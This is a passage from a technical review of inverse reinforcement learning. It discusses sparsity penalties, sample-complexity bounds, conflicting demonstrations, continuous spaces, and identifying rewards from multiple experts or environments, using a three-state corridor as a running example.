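No rule that sets λ from the expert's behaviour can work for every expert, because it must give the same λ for two experts who behave identically. For example, experts with true rewards (0, 0.5, 1) and (0, 0, 1) both always go right, but the first needs a λ between 1 and 2, while the second needs one below 1 or between 2 and 3. No λ works for an expert with true reward (0, 0.8, 1).

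Researchers can tune λ in simulations where they know the true reward and can compute the inverse learning error, but the value they choose then depends on the simulations' assumptions. For example, tuning λ on grids with a single goal gives a value that works well when there is a single goal.

Setting the penalty just below the collapse doesn't require knowing the true reward, but it doesn't get around the problem. The rule assumes that the sparsest reward is best and uses the data only to find it. Skalse and colleagues say that a common response to ambiguity is to add assumptions until only one reward remains. They prefer to ask whether the intended use can tolerate the remaining ambiguity.

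### The case for preferring sparse rewards

The best argument for the l1 penalty is that people who design a task tend to reward its goal and little else. In chess, the reward comes only at the end of the game, and a delivery robot's job is to reach an address. When the learner observes an agent built or instructed for such a task, a reward that is nonzero in only a few states is a reasonable guess.

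The experiment with the moving goal fits this case. With λ = 0.5, Zhu and colleagues' program found every position of the goal in a recording of 2,022 actions, using less than half a second of computing time. But the researchers checked only which cell had the largest reward. In the corridor, every λ below 3 gives state 3 the largest reward, and so does the margin objective without the penalty. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the whole method works on sparse tasks than that the penalty helps.

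Shehab and colleagues provide some evidence that a preference for simple rewards can help with transfer. Their agent lived on a 5 by 5 grid with a home cell and a water cell, and how much it wanted each one drifted over 50 steps. The learner assumed that a few unknown patterns, mixed in changing proportions, made up the reward at every step. To find them, it minimised the nuclear norm, which does for the number of patterns roughly what the l1 norm does for the number of non-zero entries. The researchers then added obstacles to the grid in one test and "sticky" cells, which usually hold the agent in place, in the other. They measured how probable the true expert's new behaviour was under each policy, as a log-likelihood, where higher is better:

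| Policy | Grid with obstacles | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the reward with few patterns | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| The expert's old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Maximum entropy IRL with one fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The simple reward transferred almost as well as the true one, while maximum entropy IRL did worse than reusing the old policy. The comparison favours the simple reward, since the researchers built the true reward from exactly two patterns, and maximum entropy IRL could only fit a fixed reward to changing desires. The experiment shows how much a correct assumption about structure helps, but measuring the harm from a wrong one would require true rewards with many unrelated values.

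A second argument is that people can read sparse rewards more easily. Someone inspecting a learned reward for mistakes needs to check only the few places where it isn't zero. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* makes this argument but treats sparsity as only one way to make a reward readable. A reward that takes one value in half of the world and another value in the other half is easy to understand but not sparse. The paper therefore recommends showing people several equivalent versions of a reward, each simple in a different way.

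Rewards that are easy to read can be hard to learn from. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) uses a linear programme to design a reward with a separate value for every state. A trial-and-error learner found it easier to learn from this reward than from sparse rewards for reaching a goal or subgoals. But a second dense reward, with almost no gap between the best action and the next best, did much worse than the designed one. The margin term in the IRL objective therefore helps this kind of learner, while the penalty may remove rewards that would have guided it. An agent that knows the environment and can compute the best policy directly doesn't have this problem.

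The last argument is that an l1 penalty makes its preference explicit, so people can object to it. Every method of choosing a reward involves some preference, which can be hard to see when the method looks neutral. For example, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proves that treating all rewards within some bound as equally likely can make some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any behaviour. The same happens in the corridor with normally distributed rewards. Always going right is optimal for one random reward in four, while staying put at either end and going right from the middle is optimal for only one in twelve.

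*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* corrects the imbalance with a prior that gives every deterministic policy the same weight, but the correction may fail in an environment with different transitions. An l1 penalty favors rewards that depend on few features, and this preference is at least easy to question. For example, someone who studies how people choose where to live can object that people probably care a little about many things, and use a penalty that fits this belief better.

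## Do the methods work when the environment or the policy is only estimated?

Even if real preferences aren't sparse, a small l1 norm is useful because it limits the harm that errors in the learner's model of the environment can do. In most of the examples so far, the learner knew the transition probabilities exactly. In practice it has to estimate them by counting. If an action led from one state to another in 70 of 100 trials, the learner estimates the probability as 0.7, although the true value may be 0.65.

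Estimation errors do the most damage where a margin is small. Suppose that an agent going right in state 3 of the corridor slips back to state 1 one time in a hundred, but that this never happened in the learner's trials. Under the reward (−1, 1, 1), the learner computes a margin of zero in state 3, which the optimality conditions allow. The true margin is about −0.03, so an agent that maximises this reward in the real corridor steps back to state 2 instead of copying the expert. The smallest-l1 reward, (−1/2, 0, 1), has an estimated margin of 1 in state 3 and a true margin of 0.97.

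### How a small norm protects the expert's policy

Komanduru and Honorio designed their 2019 method for estimated probabilities. It is the one-class support vector machine that requires every margin to be at least 1, with the margins computed from the estimates. The coefficients that multiply the rewards in each margin are the coordinates of an estimated point F_ai, and the method separates these points from the origin by the widest possible gap.

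If ε is the largest error in any coefficient, the error in a margin is at most ε|R1| + ε|R2| + ..., which is ε times the l1 norm of the reward. This is Hölder's inequality. If every coefficient in the corridor is within 0.1 of the truth, the margins of (−1/2, 0, 1) are off by at most 0.15. Other norms give similar bounds but measure the coefficient errors differently. The bound with the l2 norm, for example, replaces ε with the l2 norm of the errors, which with n states can be √n times the largest single error. The l1 norm suits transition probabilities because the learner can estimate each one to within a known distance.

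The proof also assumes that the IRL problem is β-strictly separable for some β > 0, meaning that some reward with an l1 norm of exactly 1 gives the expert a margin of at least β over every rival in every state. In the corridor, dividing (−1/2, 0, 1) by its norm of 1.5 gives a smallest margin of 2/3, and no other reward of norm 1 has a larger one, so the largest possible β is 2/3. In general, the largest possible β is 1 divided by the smallest norm that Komanduru and Honorio's programme allows with the true probabilities.

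The rest of the argument has two steps:

1. Take the reward that achieves β and divide it by β − ε. Its norm is now 1/(β − ε), and its estimated margins are at least (β − ε)/(β − ε) = 1. It therefore satisfies the learner's constraints. Since the learner picks the smallest reward that does so, the learned reward has a norm of at most 1/(β − ε).
2. The learned reward has estimated margins of at least 1, and each is off by at most ε times the norm. The true margins are therefore at least 1 − ε/(β − ε).

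When ε is at most β/2, this lower limit is at least zero, so the expert's policy is optimal under the learned reward in the real environment. At ε = β/2, the proof doesn't rule out ties. At ε = β/4, every true margin is at least 2/3, so the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

The guarantee covers only the expert's policy, not the ranking of the others.

### How many samples are enough?

An error in the transition probabilities grows on its way to the coefficients, because the inverse matrix adds up all the powers of the estimated transition table. Komanduru and Honorio show that if every probability is within η of the truth, every coefficient is within

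2η × ((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²

where n is the number of states. For five states and γ = 0.1, the multiplier is about 3.5. For γ = 0.9, it is 920.

Combining this with a standard result on estimating probabilities by counting gives the full bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expert's policy is optimal under the learned reward if the number of samples m satisfies

m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) × [((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² × log(4nk/δ)

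Here k is the number of actions, and α is the least chance of reaching any given state in one step from the starting state. For 5 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.1, β = 0.0032 and δ = 0.05, the factors are:

- 64/β² = 6.25 million
- (1.4/0.81)² = 2.99
- log(2000) = 7.6

Their product is about 1.4 × 10⁸, and dividing it by α gives the bound. The probabilities of reaching the five states add up to 1, so α is at most 0.2 and the bound is at least 700 million samples. With γ = 0.9, the bound would be about 10¹³/α.

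These numbers are so large mainly because β is so small. The corridor's β is about 200 times larger, which would cut the requirement by a factor of about 43,000 if nothing else changed. The bound is still very cautious for the corridor. The probabilities there must be accurate to within 1/48, which takes about 25,000 trials of each action in each state by the same counting result. One trial of each would reveal the true transitions because they are deterministic, but the bound also covers environments with random transitions.

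Nobody knows β in advance, so Komanduru and Honorio also give a test that doesn't use it. The learner computes a likely upper limit on ε from the number of samples and multiplies it by the norm of the learned reward. If the result is below 1, every true margin is positive. This test can succeed with fewer samples than the bound requires. When the learned norm is close to 1/β, the test allows errors of almost β instead of β/2, which takes about a quarter of the samples.

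### Tests on random environments

Komanduru and Honorio compared their method with Ng and Russell's penalised programme in random environments with γ = 0.1. They used 30 environments with 5 states and 5 actions, 30 with 7 of each and 20 with 10 of each. In some environments an action could lead to any state, while in others it usually led to one of a few states, as in Ng and Russell's grid. The learner estimated the transition probabilities by taking random actions from random starting states, and both methods used the same estimates. A trial succeeded if the learned reward had no negative margin under the true probabilities.

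Their method's success rate rose with the number of samples and reached almost 100% shortly after the number they marked as sufficient. The success rate of Ng and Russell's programme stayed much lower. The marked number probably leaves out the constants in the bound, since the full bound would guarantee success by that point. Without constants, n² log(nk)/β² is about 8 million samples for the five-state environments, far below the 700 million that the full formula requires.

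The measure of success, if anything, favours Ng and Russell's programme, because only their programme can return a reward of zero, which has no negative margins and so always passes. When their programme fails, it is probably because it maximises the sum of the margins and allows individual margins to be exactly zero. A margin that is exactly zero under the estimated probabilities will often be negative under the true ones, and collecting more data doesn't change this.

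### Lower bounds and newer guarantees

The sample bound shows how much data is enough, but not how much is necessary. To address the second question, Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a family of environments with two actions. The expert's action always leads to every state with equal probability, and the other action differs slightly from one environment to the next. Each environment has its own reward, which makes the expert's action optimal in that environment and in none of the others. A learner that can't tell which environment it is in will probably return a reward that fails, and telling the environments apart takes many samples because they produce such similar data.

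For large n, they prove that a learner fails at least half the time if it has no more than about

(½ log n − log 2)/(2n(n − 2)β²)

samples, times a factor slightly below 1 when β is small. For 7 states and β = 0.0032 this gives roughly 370, while the 2019 formula with 7 actions gives 200 million divided by α. Both bounds grow with 1/β², so the cost of a thin margin is real. They disagree about the number of states. If β is as large as the construction comfortably allows, the lower bound grows like n log n and the upper bound like n⁵ log n.

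In experiments with 7 states and 7 actions, Komanduru and Honorio tested five methods, including their own, Ng and Russell's programme, and Bayesian IRL with a Laplace prior. All five succeeded less than half the time near the theorem's lower bound on sample size and improved only well above it. These results are consistent with the theorem but are only a weak test of it, because 370 samples is fewer than 8 for each of the 49 state-action pairs.

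Later work mostly estimates the whole feasible set, which doesn't require strict separability. Metelli and colleagues prove that, for tasks with H steps, S states and A actions, any method needs on the order of

H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/Δ²

samples in the worst environment, where Δ is the tolerated distance between the estimated set and the true one. Trying every action in every state equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. When there are many states, the requirement grows with S²A. For discounted tasks where the learner also observes less skilled experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) gives a lower bound of order S²A/(Δ²(1 − γ)²), with the same dependence on states and actions. These bounds don't include the cost of choosing a reward. A learner that picks one on the edge of an estimated set still risks picking one outside the true set.

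They also assume that the learner can try any action it wants, but some actions may never appear in fixed recordings. *Reward Compatibility* describes work on this case that estimates a smaller set inside the feasible set and a larger set around it, rather than the feasible set itself. If a learner in the corridor has only seen the action "right", it doesn't know where "left" leads. The smaller set contains the rewards under which going right is optimal wherever left leads, which requires R2 = R3 and R1 no larger than either. The larger set contains the rewards under which going right is optimal for at least one possible effect of going left. That is every reward, because left might always lead to the worst state. The reward (0, 0, 1) is in the larger set but not the smaller one. Lazzati and colleagues report an upper bound of order H⁴S²C*/Δ² for a closely related problem with fixed data,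 where C* measures how poorly the recordings cover the relevant behaviour.

### An expert known only from trajectories

The learner may also have to estimate the expert's policy. If the expert is deterministic and never errs, one visit to a state reveals the expert's action there. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* bounds the number of trajectories needed to see every state the expert visits. Suppose a trajectory passes through the least visited of these states with probability p. After N trajectories, the chance of having missed at least one of them is at most the number of such states times (1 − p)^N. With 20 states and p = 1%, about 600 trajectories make this chance less than 5%.

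Ng and Russell's third algorithm doesn't need the expert's action in every state, because it compares the estimated values of whole policies. In each round, it looks for feature weights between −1 and 1 that maximise

Σ_j p(expert's value − value of rival policy j)

where p(x) is x if x is positive and 2x if it is negative. A rival that beats the expert therefore counts twice as much against the weights as an equally large lead counts in their favour. The problem is still a linear programme, because p(x) is simply the smaller of x and 2x.

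Suppose one set of weights puts the expert 5 ahead of one rival and 2 behind another, while a second set puts it 2 ahead of the first rival and level with the other. A plain sum gives the first set the higher score, 3 to 2. Doubling the penalty for falling behind gives the second set the higher score, 2 to 1. But this method can still favor weights under which the expert isn't optimal. Weights that put the expert 7 ahead and 2 behind score 3 with the doubled penalty, more than either set.

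Hard constraints would be risky here because the values are only estimates. If the returns of single trajectories have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 25 returns has a standard error of 0.2. A policy that is truly 0.1 worse than the expert's under the expert's reward will then often have a higher estimated value. With hard constraints, the learner would have to reject that reward.

Every round also requires solving a reinforcement learning problem to find the next rival policy. In the version that The Gradient describes, the loop ends after a large number of rounds. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call the proposal "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step.

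### Demonstrations that conflict

Averaging over trajectories reduces random noise, but not the effect of an expert who changes goals. Suppose the corridor expert walks from state 1 to state 3, rests there for a step, walks back to state 1 and rests again. The expert has then taken both actions in every state. If these choices were all optimal for one fixed reward, the three states would have equal value, so only constant rewards would fit.

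Without the rests, the learner finds a wrong explanation instead of finding none. The expert now goes right in state 1, left in state 3 and both ways in state 2. The reward (0, 1, 0) explains this perfectly, because someone who wants to be in state 2 as often as possible would behave this way.

The remedy of Zhu and colleagues splits the recording into pieces with one subgoal each. For each piece, the learner cuts the transition table down to the states visited in it, then scales up any rows that no longer add up to 1. If an action leads only to states outside the piece, the learner treats it as staying in the current state.

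This discards some information. If a piece of the corridor contains only states 2 and 3, and the expert goes right in both, then going left from state 2 leads outside the piece, so the programme compares going right with staying in state 2. The learner can no longer use the fact that the expert also chose not to go to state 1.

Rescaling can distort random transitions more. Zhu and colleagues' grid with the moving target has five actions, and each move has a 10% chance of going in a random direction. Suppose the expert is crossing a row of cells, and the random moves are split evenly among the five options. Moving up then leads up 92% of the time and gives each of the other four results 2% of the time. Only advancing, going back and staying put keep to the expert's path. Rescaling gives each of these a probability of one third, so "up" becomes a random step along the path in the programme.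 Zhu and colleagues expect such changes to cause only approximation errors in many cases.

In the test, the expert chased 48 targets, taking about 42 actions for each, so an average piece covered less than 2% of the grid. The program found every target, but this was an easy test of its ability to find goals. The researchers gave the program the times at which the target moved, and since the target moves when the expert reaches it, the last cell of each piece is the target's location. The result does show that splitting prevents the collapse to zero.

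For real recordings, Zhu and colleagues suggest finding the boundaries with methods that detect changes in a time series, or with statistical models of hidden goals. Errors in the boundaries can change the inferred reward. For example, if the first corridor piece ends one step late, it includes the expert's first step left, from state 3. Both actions in state 3 must then be optimal, which forces R2 = R3 and removes the reason to prefer state 3 to state 2. Splitting too often is also a problem, because a learner that may start a new piece at every step can explain any behaviour, including mistakes. Shehab and colleagues' rule of choosing the fewest reward changes would limit this.

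### Continuous states and actions

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so the learner can't list a reward for each state or write down every optimality condition. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, treat this case. They work with costs, which the expert minimises, instead of rewards. The learner builds both the cost c and an estimate u of the lowest total cost achievable from each state out of a limited number of chosen functions. For each state x and action a, it computes a gap:

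gap(x, a) = c(x, a) + γ × (expected u at the next state) − u(x)

The expert's policy is optimal if no gap is negative and the gaps of the expert's actions are zero. The gap corresponds to the shortfall A in the explicit formula for the feasible set. Estimates cannot be expected to satisfy these conditions exactly, so the learner minimises a violation v, where every gap must be at least −v and the expert's total discounted gap must be at most v. The expert's policy is then within v(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal under the learned cost, or 101v when γ is 0.99.

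A constant cost would satisfy these conditions with no violation. To exclude it, Kamoutsi and colleagues require the gaps, integrated over all states and actions, to equal 1. Under a constant cost every gap is zero, at least if the agent can reach every state. In the corridor, the gaps under (0, 0, 1) are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5 for going left and zero for going right. They sum to 1.5, so the normalisation scales the reward to (0, 0, 2/3). The reward (0, 0.4, 0.8) also meets the requirement but ranks some policies differently. The requirement fixes the scale and excludes constants, but leaves the other feasible rewards. When several solutions tie, Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest a rule such as taking the one with the smallest l2 norm.

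The exclusion also weakens once v is above zero. A learner can set the cost to zero and make u too low by the same amount everywhere, which gives every gap the same small positive value. In the numerical test, where states and actions both range from −10 to 10 and γ is 0.99, this solution has a violation of 0.25. A learned cost with a violation near 0.25 therefore explains the expert no better than a zero cost does.

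A limit θ on the l1 norm of the coefficients of c and u keeps the problem linear and favours costs built from few functions. Kamoutsi and colleagues add that it can reduce the number of samples needed. Its effect depends on the units, because it applies to the coefficients. In their test, the functions include x²a², which reaches 10,000, and the constant 1, so the same coefficient allows a far larger cost for the first than for the second.

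Because there are infinitely many conditions, the learner checks the gaps only at randomly drawn pairs of states and actions. A theorem gives a number of pairs that is enough to keep violations elsewhere small with high probability. Halving the extra violation multiplies this number by at least 4 if states and actions have two dimensions in total, and by about 1,000 if they have ten. An earlier method for continuous states also scales exponentially with dimension, and Kamoutsi and colleagues recommend their own method for small and medium-sized problems.

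A learner that has only recorded trajectories and a simulator also needs enough trajectories to estimate the expert's total cost. By the paper's formula, an accuracy of 0.1 at 95% confidence in the test problem would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ trajectories, even with θ = 1.

The test system had one state variable, one action and random disturbances, and the expert minimised x² + a². In 1,000 repeated runs, the learned cost met the required accuracy more often as the number of sampled pairs grew, and it did so with far fewer samples than the theorems require. The method needed many more pairs when the transition probabilities were unknown. The setting was favourable, because x² and a² were among the nine functions available for building the cost. The tests measured only how close the expert was to optimal under the learned cost. Many costs would make the expert's behaviour close to optimal, so the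 results don't show whether the method recovered x² + a².

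## Can more evidence replace the penalty?

Longer recordings of the same expert in the same environment reduce estimation errors, but they can't remove the ambiguity that the penalty resolves by assumption. No matter how long we watch the corridor expert go right, we can't learn whether it prefers state 2 to state 1. For that we need a different kind of evidence, such as the expert's behaviour in another environment, its mistakes, or the behaviour of several people with the same goal.

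*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates three sources of ambiguity. It calls the first two, constant rewards and changes of scale or zero point, representational ambiguity. The third is experimental ambiguity, where the expert has never been in a situation that would show which of two different rewards it has.

No observation can remove representational ambiguity. An expert with a constant reward might do anything, including act like an expert with preferences, so a learner only has to be right about experts whose reward isn't constant. For these experts, Amin and Singh fix the representation by giving the worst state a reward of 0 and the best state a reward of 1. In the corridor, that leaves only the reward for state 2 to determine, which the penalty could not set to 0.8 at any λ.

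### Letting the learner choose the environments

Experimental ambiguity disappears if the learner can build any environment out of the same states and watch the expert in each one. Amin and Singh's algorithm first looks for the best and the worst state. It pairs up the states and lets the expert either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. If the expert stays in state 3 when it could switch to state 2, then R3 is at least R2. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates.

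Every remaining state then gets a lever like the one used to test state 2 earlier. Pulling it leads permanently to the best state with probability q and to the worst otherwise. The expert stays put if the state's reward, on the scale from 0 to 1, is above q. An expert with the reward (0, 0.8, 1) stays in state 2 at q = 0.5 and q = 0.75, and pulls the lever at q = 0.875. Each choice halves the interval that contains the reward, and the searches run in parallel because every state has its own lever. With 100 states, the learner needs 7 environments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 to estimate all other rewards to within 0.01.

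This result assumes that rewards depend only on states, that the expert is perfectly optimal and that the learner sees the expert's choice in every state. If the expert makes one mistake, the search moves into the wrong half of the interval, and later answers can't bring it back. Amin and Singh themselves consider it unrealistic that a learner could change the environment at will.

Their second algorithm chooses from a fixed list of environments. Each time, it picks the one guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards, whatever the expert does there. This greedy rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible plan.

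They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid where the learner could place walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The error was the largest gap between the estimated and true reward in any cell. With a single maze, Ng and Russell's penalised programme had an average error above 5, even with the best of 100 random mazes and the best of ten values of λ. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had an error of 0.27 and the better of two random ways of choosing mazes had 0.97. An estimate with 10 in the right cell and zero elsewhere would have an error of exactly 1, so the random mazes may have revealed little more than the cell worth 10, while the greedy rule also found the small rewards.

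After each round, the learner still used the l1-penalised programme, with λ = 0.5, to pick a reward from those that fitted all the mazes. The extra mazes made the choice of λ less important. Much smaller values gave similar results, though values near 1 still made the reward collapse to zero.

### Corrections from task to task

Usually the learner doesn't get to choose its environments. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh study a learner that faces a sequence of tasks on behalf of a person. The person's own reward θ stays the same, and each task adds a known reward. In their example, the task reward is for parking a car, while θ covers things like not boxing in the neighbours. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy is worse than the person's best by more than ε, the learner has made a mistake, and the person shows it the best policy.

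In the blocked corridor, for example, a learner that has inferred the reward (−1, 0, 1) settles in state 2. A person whose true reward is (0.2, 0, 1) corrects it by staying in state 1. That one demonstration rules out every reward under which state 2 is better than state 1.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of rewards, that contains θ, and acts on the reward at its centre. Its policy is the best one for the centre, so the person's policy can't be better under the centre, yet it is better by more than ε under θ. The task reward cancels when we compare the two, and what is left places θ on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and wraps the smallest possible ellipsoid around the rest. Each cut reduces the volume by a minimum percentage, while the rewards within ε/2 of θ always survive, so the number of mistakes can't exceed

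2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

where d is the number of states minus one, since one state can serve as the zero point. For the corridor and ε = 0.1, on a scale where rewards lie between −1 and 1 and values are averages per step, this is 48 mistakes. For 100 states it is about 119,000. Amin and colleagues also prove that some sequences of tasks force a number of mistakes proportional to d, so part of this growth is unavoidable.

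The guarantee covers the learner's behaviour but does not identify the reward. If the same task keeps coming back, the learner makes no more mistakes after the first demonstration and learns nothing more about θ. The remaining ambiguity can still cause mistakes on a new kind of task.

If the learner can choose the tasks, the number of demonstrations it needs to find θ doesn't depend on the number of states. In every state, the person chooses between staying and moving to a reference state with zero reward. The learner varies the known task reward, again by halving intervals, to find where the person's choice flips. The task reward has known units, so this also fixes the scale of θ, provided that people take the stated task reward at face value when weighing it against their own preferences.

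The person also has to notice mistakes. Amin and colleagues extend the method to single recordings. The person takes over in the state where the learner went wrong, because a demonstration from the usual starting point might never reach that state. Using single recordings increases the bound on mistakes by a factor of about 1/ε².

### One reward for every value function

Experts who choose partly at random reveal more in a single environment. Cao and colleagues study the maximum causal entropy expert, and the weight on its bonus for randomness is the temperature, τ. This expert takes action a in state s with probability

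π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ)

where Q and V include the bonus. Taking logarithms gives τ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

So far this only restates the definitions, with v as the expert's true value function. Cao and colleagues prove that we can replace v with any function of the state. For each choice of v, there is exactly one reward under which π is the expert's policy and v is the value function. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. The n missing numbers are the values of v. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar had already proved in 2002 that an agent's choices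 determine its preferences only up to a function of the state.

Suppose the corridor expert has the reward (0, 0, 1) and a temperature of 0.25. It goes right 70% of the time in state 1, 95% in state 2 and 88% in state 3. Two choices of v give two quite different explanations:

| State | Reward for left and right if v = 0 everywhere | Reward for left and right if v = (0.61, 1.04, 2.06) |
|---|---|---|
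| 1 | −0.30, −0.09 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.74, −0.01 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | −0.54, −0.03 | 1, 1 |

With v = 0, the expert seems to dislike going left and not to care where it ends up. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods implicitly assume this kind of short-sighted expert.

If the learner knows that rewards depend only on states, the two actions in each state must have the same reward, and in the corridor this fixes v up to a constant. The learner can also check this assumption against the expert's behaviour. Under it, the log odds of going right in state 2 must equal the sum of the log odds in states 1 and 3, as they do here (2.9 = 0.87 + 2.03). If they didn't, no reward on states alone would explain the behaviour.

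### Two discount factors or two environments

Without the assumption about states, a second expert with the same reward and a different discount can supply the missing numbers. Let the discounts be γ1 and γ2, and suppose that two rewards both explain both experts. By the formula, the difference D between these rewards has the form

D(s, a) = x(s) − γ1 × (expected x of the next state) = y(s) − γ2 × (expected y of the next state)

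for some functions x and y. In state 1 of the corridor, going right leads to state 2 and going left leads back to state 1. Subtracting D for one action from D for the other gives γ1(x1 − x2) = γ2(y1 − y2), so γ1x − γ2y has the same value in states 1 and 2. State 3 shows in the same way that it has the same value in states 2 and 3. Call this value c. Putting it back into the equation for D gives x − y = c in every state.

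Each state therefore satisfies the same two equations, x − y = c and γ1x − γ2y = c. If the discounts differ, the equations have a single solution, so x and y are the same in every state. D is then constant too, and the reward is fixed up to a constant. If the discounts are equal, c must be zero and any x = y is a solution.

Two environments with different transitions can be enough to identify the reward, even with a single discount factor. Swapping the controls in the corridor works, even if the reward may depend on the action. After the swap, an expert who wants to be in state 3 will mostly press "left", while one who dislikes pressing "left" will keep pressing "right". But according to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment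 and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

A deadline can also replace the second expert. The learner can separate immediate from future rewards by how the expert's choices shift as time runs out, if the reward doesn't change over time and the learner knows any final reward and the expert's choice probabilities at each remaining step. In the corridor, three moves from state 1 are enough, according to a condition from Cao and colleagues.

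Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition for two experts into a computable test. For each action a, the test places the matrices I − γ1T1_a and I − γ2T2_a side by side, where T1_a and T2_a hold the transition probabilities in the two environments, and then stacks the results for all actions. With n states, the reward is fixed up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. There are 2n unknown values, n for each expert, and one combination of them, the constant, can never be determined. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the required 2 × 18 − 1.

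The reward can be hard to estimate even when the test is passed. In the corridor calculation, solving for x means dividing by γ1 − γ2. With discounts of 0.5 and 0.9, this multiplies errors in the estimated choice probabilities by about 2.5, but with 0.5 and 0.51 it multiplies them by 100. Errors in the transition probabilities can also make a matrix seem to have a higher rank than it does. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test for estimated tables. It requires the second smallest singular value, which measures how close the rank is to dropping, to exceed a threshold proportional to the error.

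Both experts must also have the same reward, and the learner must know how random their choices are (their temperatures). If the experts share a temperature and the learner has the wrong value for it, again only the scale of the reward changes. But if one expert is more careless than the other, a learner that assumes equal temperatures will mistake part of the difference in care for a difference in incentives.

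### When the reward stays open but transfers anyway

Some rewards stay ambiguous no matter how many experts we observe. Suppose a lamp above the corridor goes on and off at random, whatever the agent does. An expert might like light, but its actions can't affect the lamp, so liking light adds the same amount to the value of every policy. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes such an exogenous variable, like the weather or a stock market. The ambiguity is harmless unless the agent gains a way to control the variable, such as a switch for the lamp.

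They therefore ask for less than the full reward. Two experts are enough to predict the best policy in a third environment if an expert there would reveal nothing new about the reward. This means that adding the third environment must raise the matrix's rank by exactly n, because it adds n unknown values and all the new information goes into determining them. If the rank rises by more, some reward that fits both experts leads to a worse policy in the third environment.

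On a grid of 400 states with wind that pushes the agent, experts in four different wind patterns were enough to predict the best policy in another pattern, but not to identify the reward. Similarly, in a model of a company's investment decisions, two experts did not identify the reward, with a rank of 552 where identification required 799, but they did determine the policy for a third company facing much larger random shocks. When the reward was known to be a weighted sum of three quantities from the company's accounts, the same two experts determined it exactly.

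Villin and colleagues combine this with choosing environments. Their learner first cycles through the available environments, then asks for demonstrations in the one that would add the most information. They tested it in the setting where a reward from a single environment did worse than copying the expert. After 100 demonstrations, choosing among ten varied environments cut the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments from 0.24 to 0.14, or to 0.13 without the initial cycling. Cycling throughout gave 0.20, no better than copying the expert. The remaining loss may come from too few demonstrations, or from differences that the ten environments could not reveal however many demonstrations the learner received in them.

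In a second test, with 100 random mazes, their method often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders evenly, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally rewarding. An l1 penalty assumes this about most states, but here the learner learned it by observing the expert.

### Experts who fall short

Kim and colleagues use several imperfect demonstrators in one environment. Someone specifies an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and the learner keeps only the rewards consistent with every bound. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The bounds also allow for occasional mistakes. For the corridor expert who occasionally steps left from state 2, allowing a small shortfall keeps (0, 0, 1) in the set.

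One test of the method used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy by 0.39 with one demonstrator and by 0.04 with all 20. With a maximum entropy method, the shortfall stayed at about 0.55 because the method treated the demonstrators' ignorance of other shortcuts as a preference against them. A similar test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned reward ranked the best response above a near miss 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five.

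If the declared shortfalls are too small, they can exclude the true reward. If they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them as hyperparameters, which brings back some of the arbitrariness of λ. Constant rewards remain feasible however many demonstrators there are, so the learner still needs a rule for choosing a reward. Kim and colleagues choose the one that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a poor baseline policy, which again maximises a margin.

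### Assumptions about structure

Shehab and colleagues still assume that the reward changes as rarely as possible, but they state this assumption openly and examine what follows from it. When the reward may change at every step, the formula of Cao and colleagues leaves one free function v per step, which amounts to 1,250 free numbers on their 5 by 5 grid with 50 steps. The assumption therefore largely determines which reward is chosen.

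The reward with the fewest changes is the true one only if the true reward is itself simple. They therefore also tested whether the algorithm could recover ten random rewards that each changed five times. Given the expert's exact policy, it found all five changes. When the policy was estimated from trajectories, it needed 8 million of them to find all five. With 1 million it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 only 1.1. It never found more than five, so with little data it tends to choose too simple a reward, much as a large λ does.

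Their other assumption is that the reward at every step is a combination of a few patterns. The recovered patterns are then not unique, because any mixture of the home pattern and the water pattern can be used as one of the patterns. The researchers aligned the recovered patterns with the true ones before comparing them, which nobody could do with a real expert, because the true patterns would be unknown.

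### What each route demands

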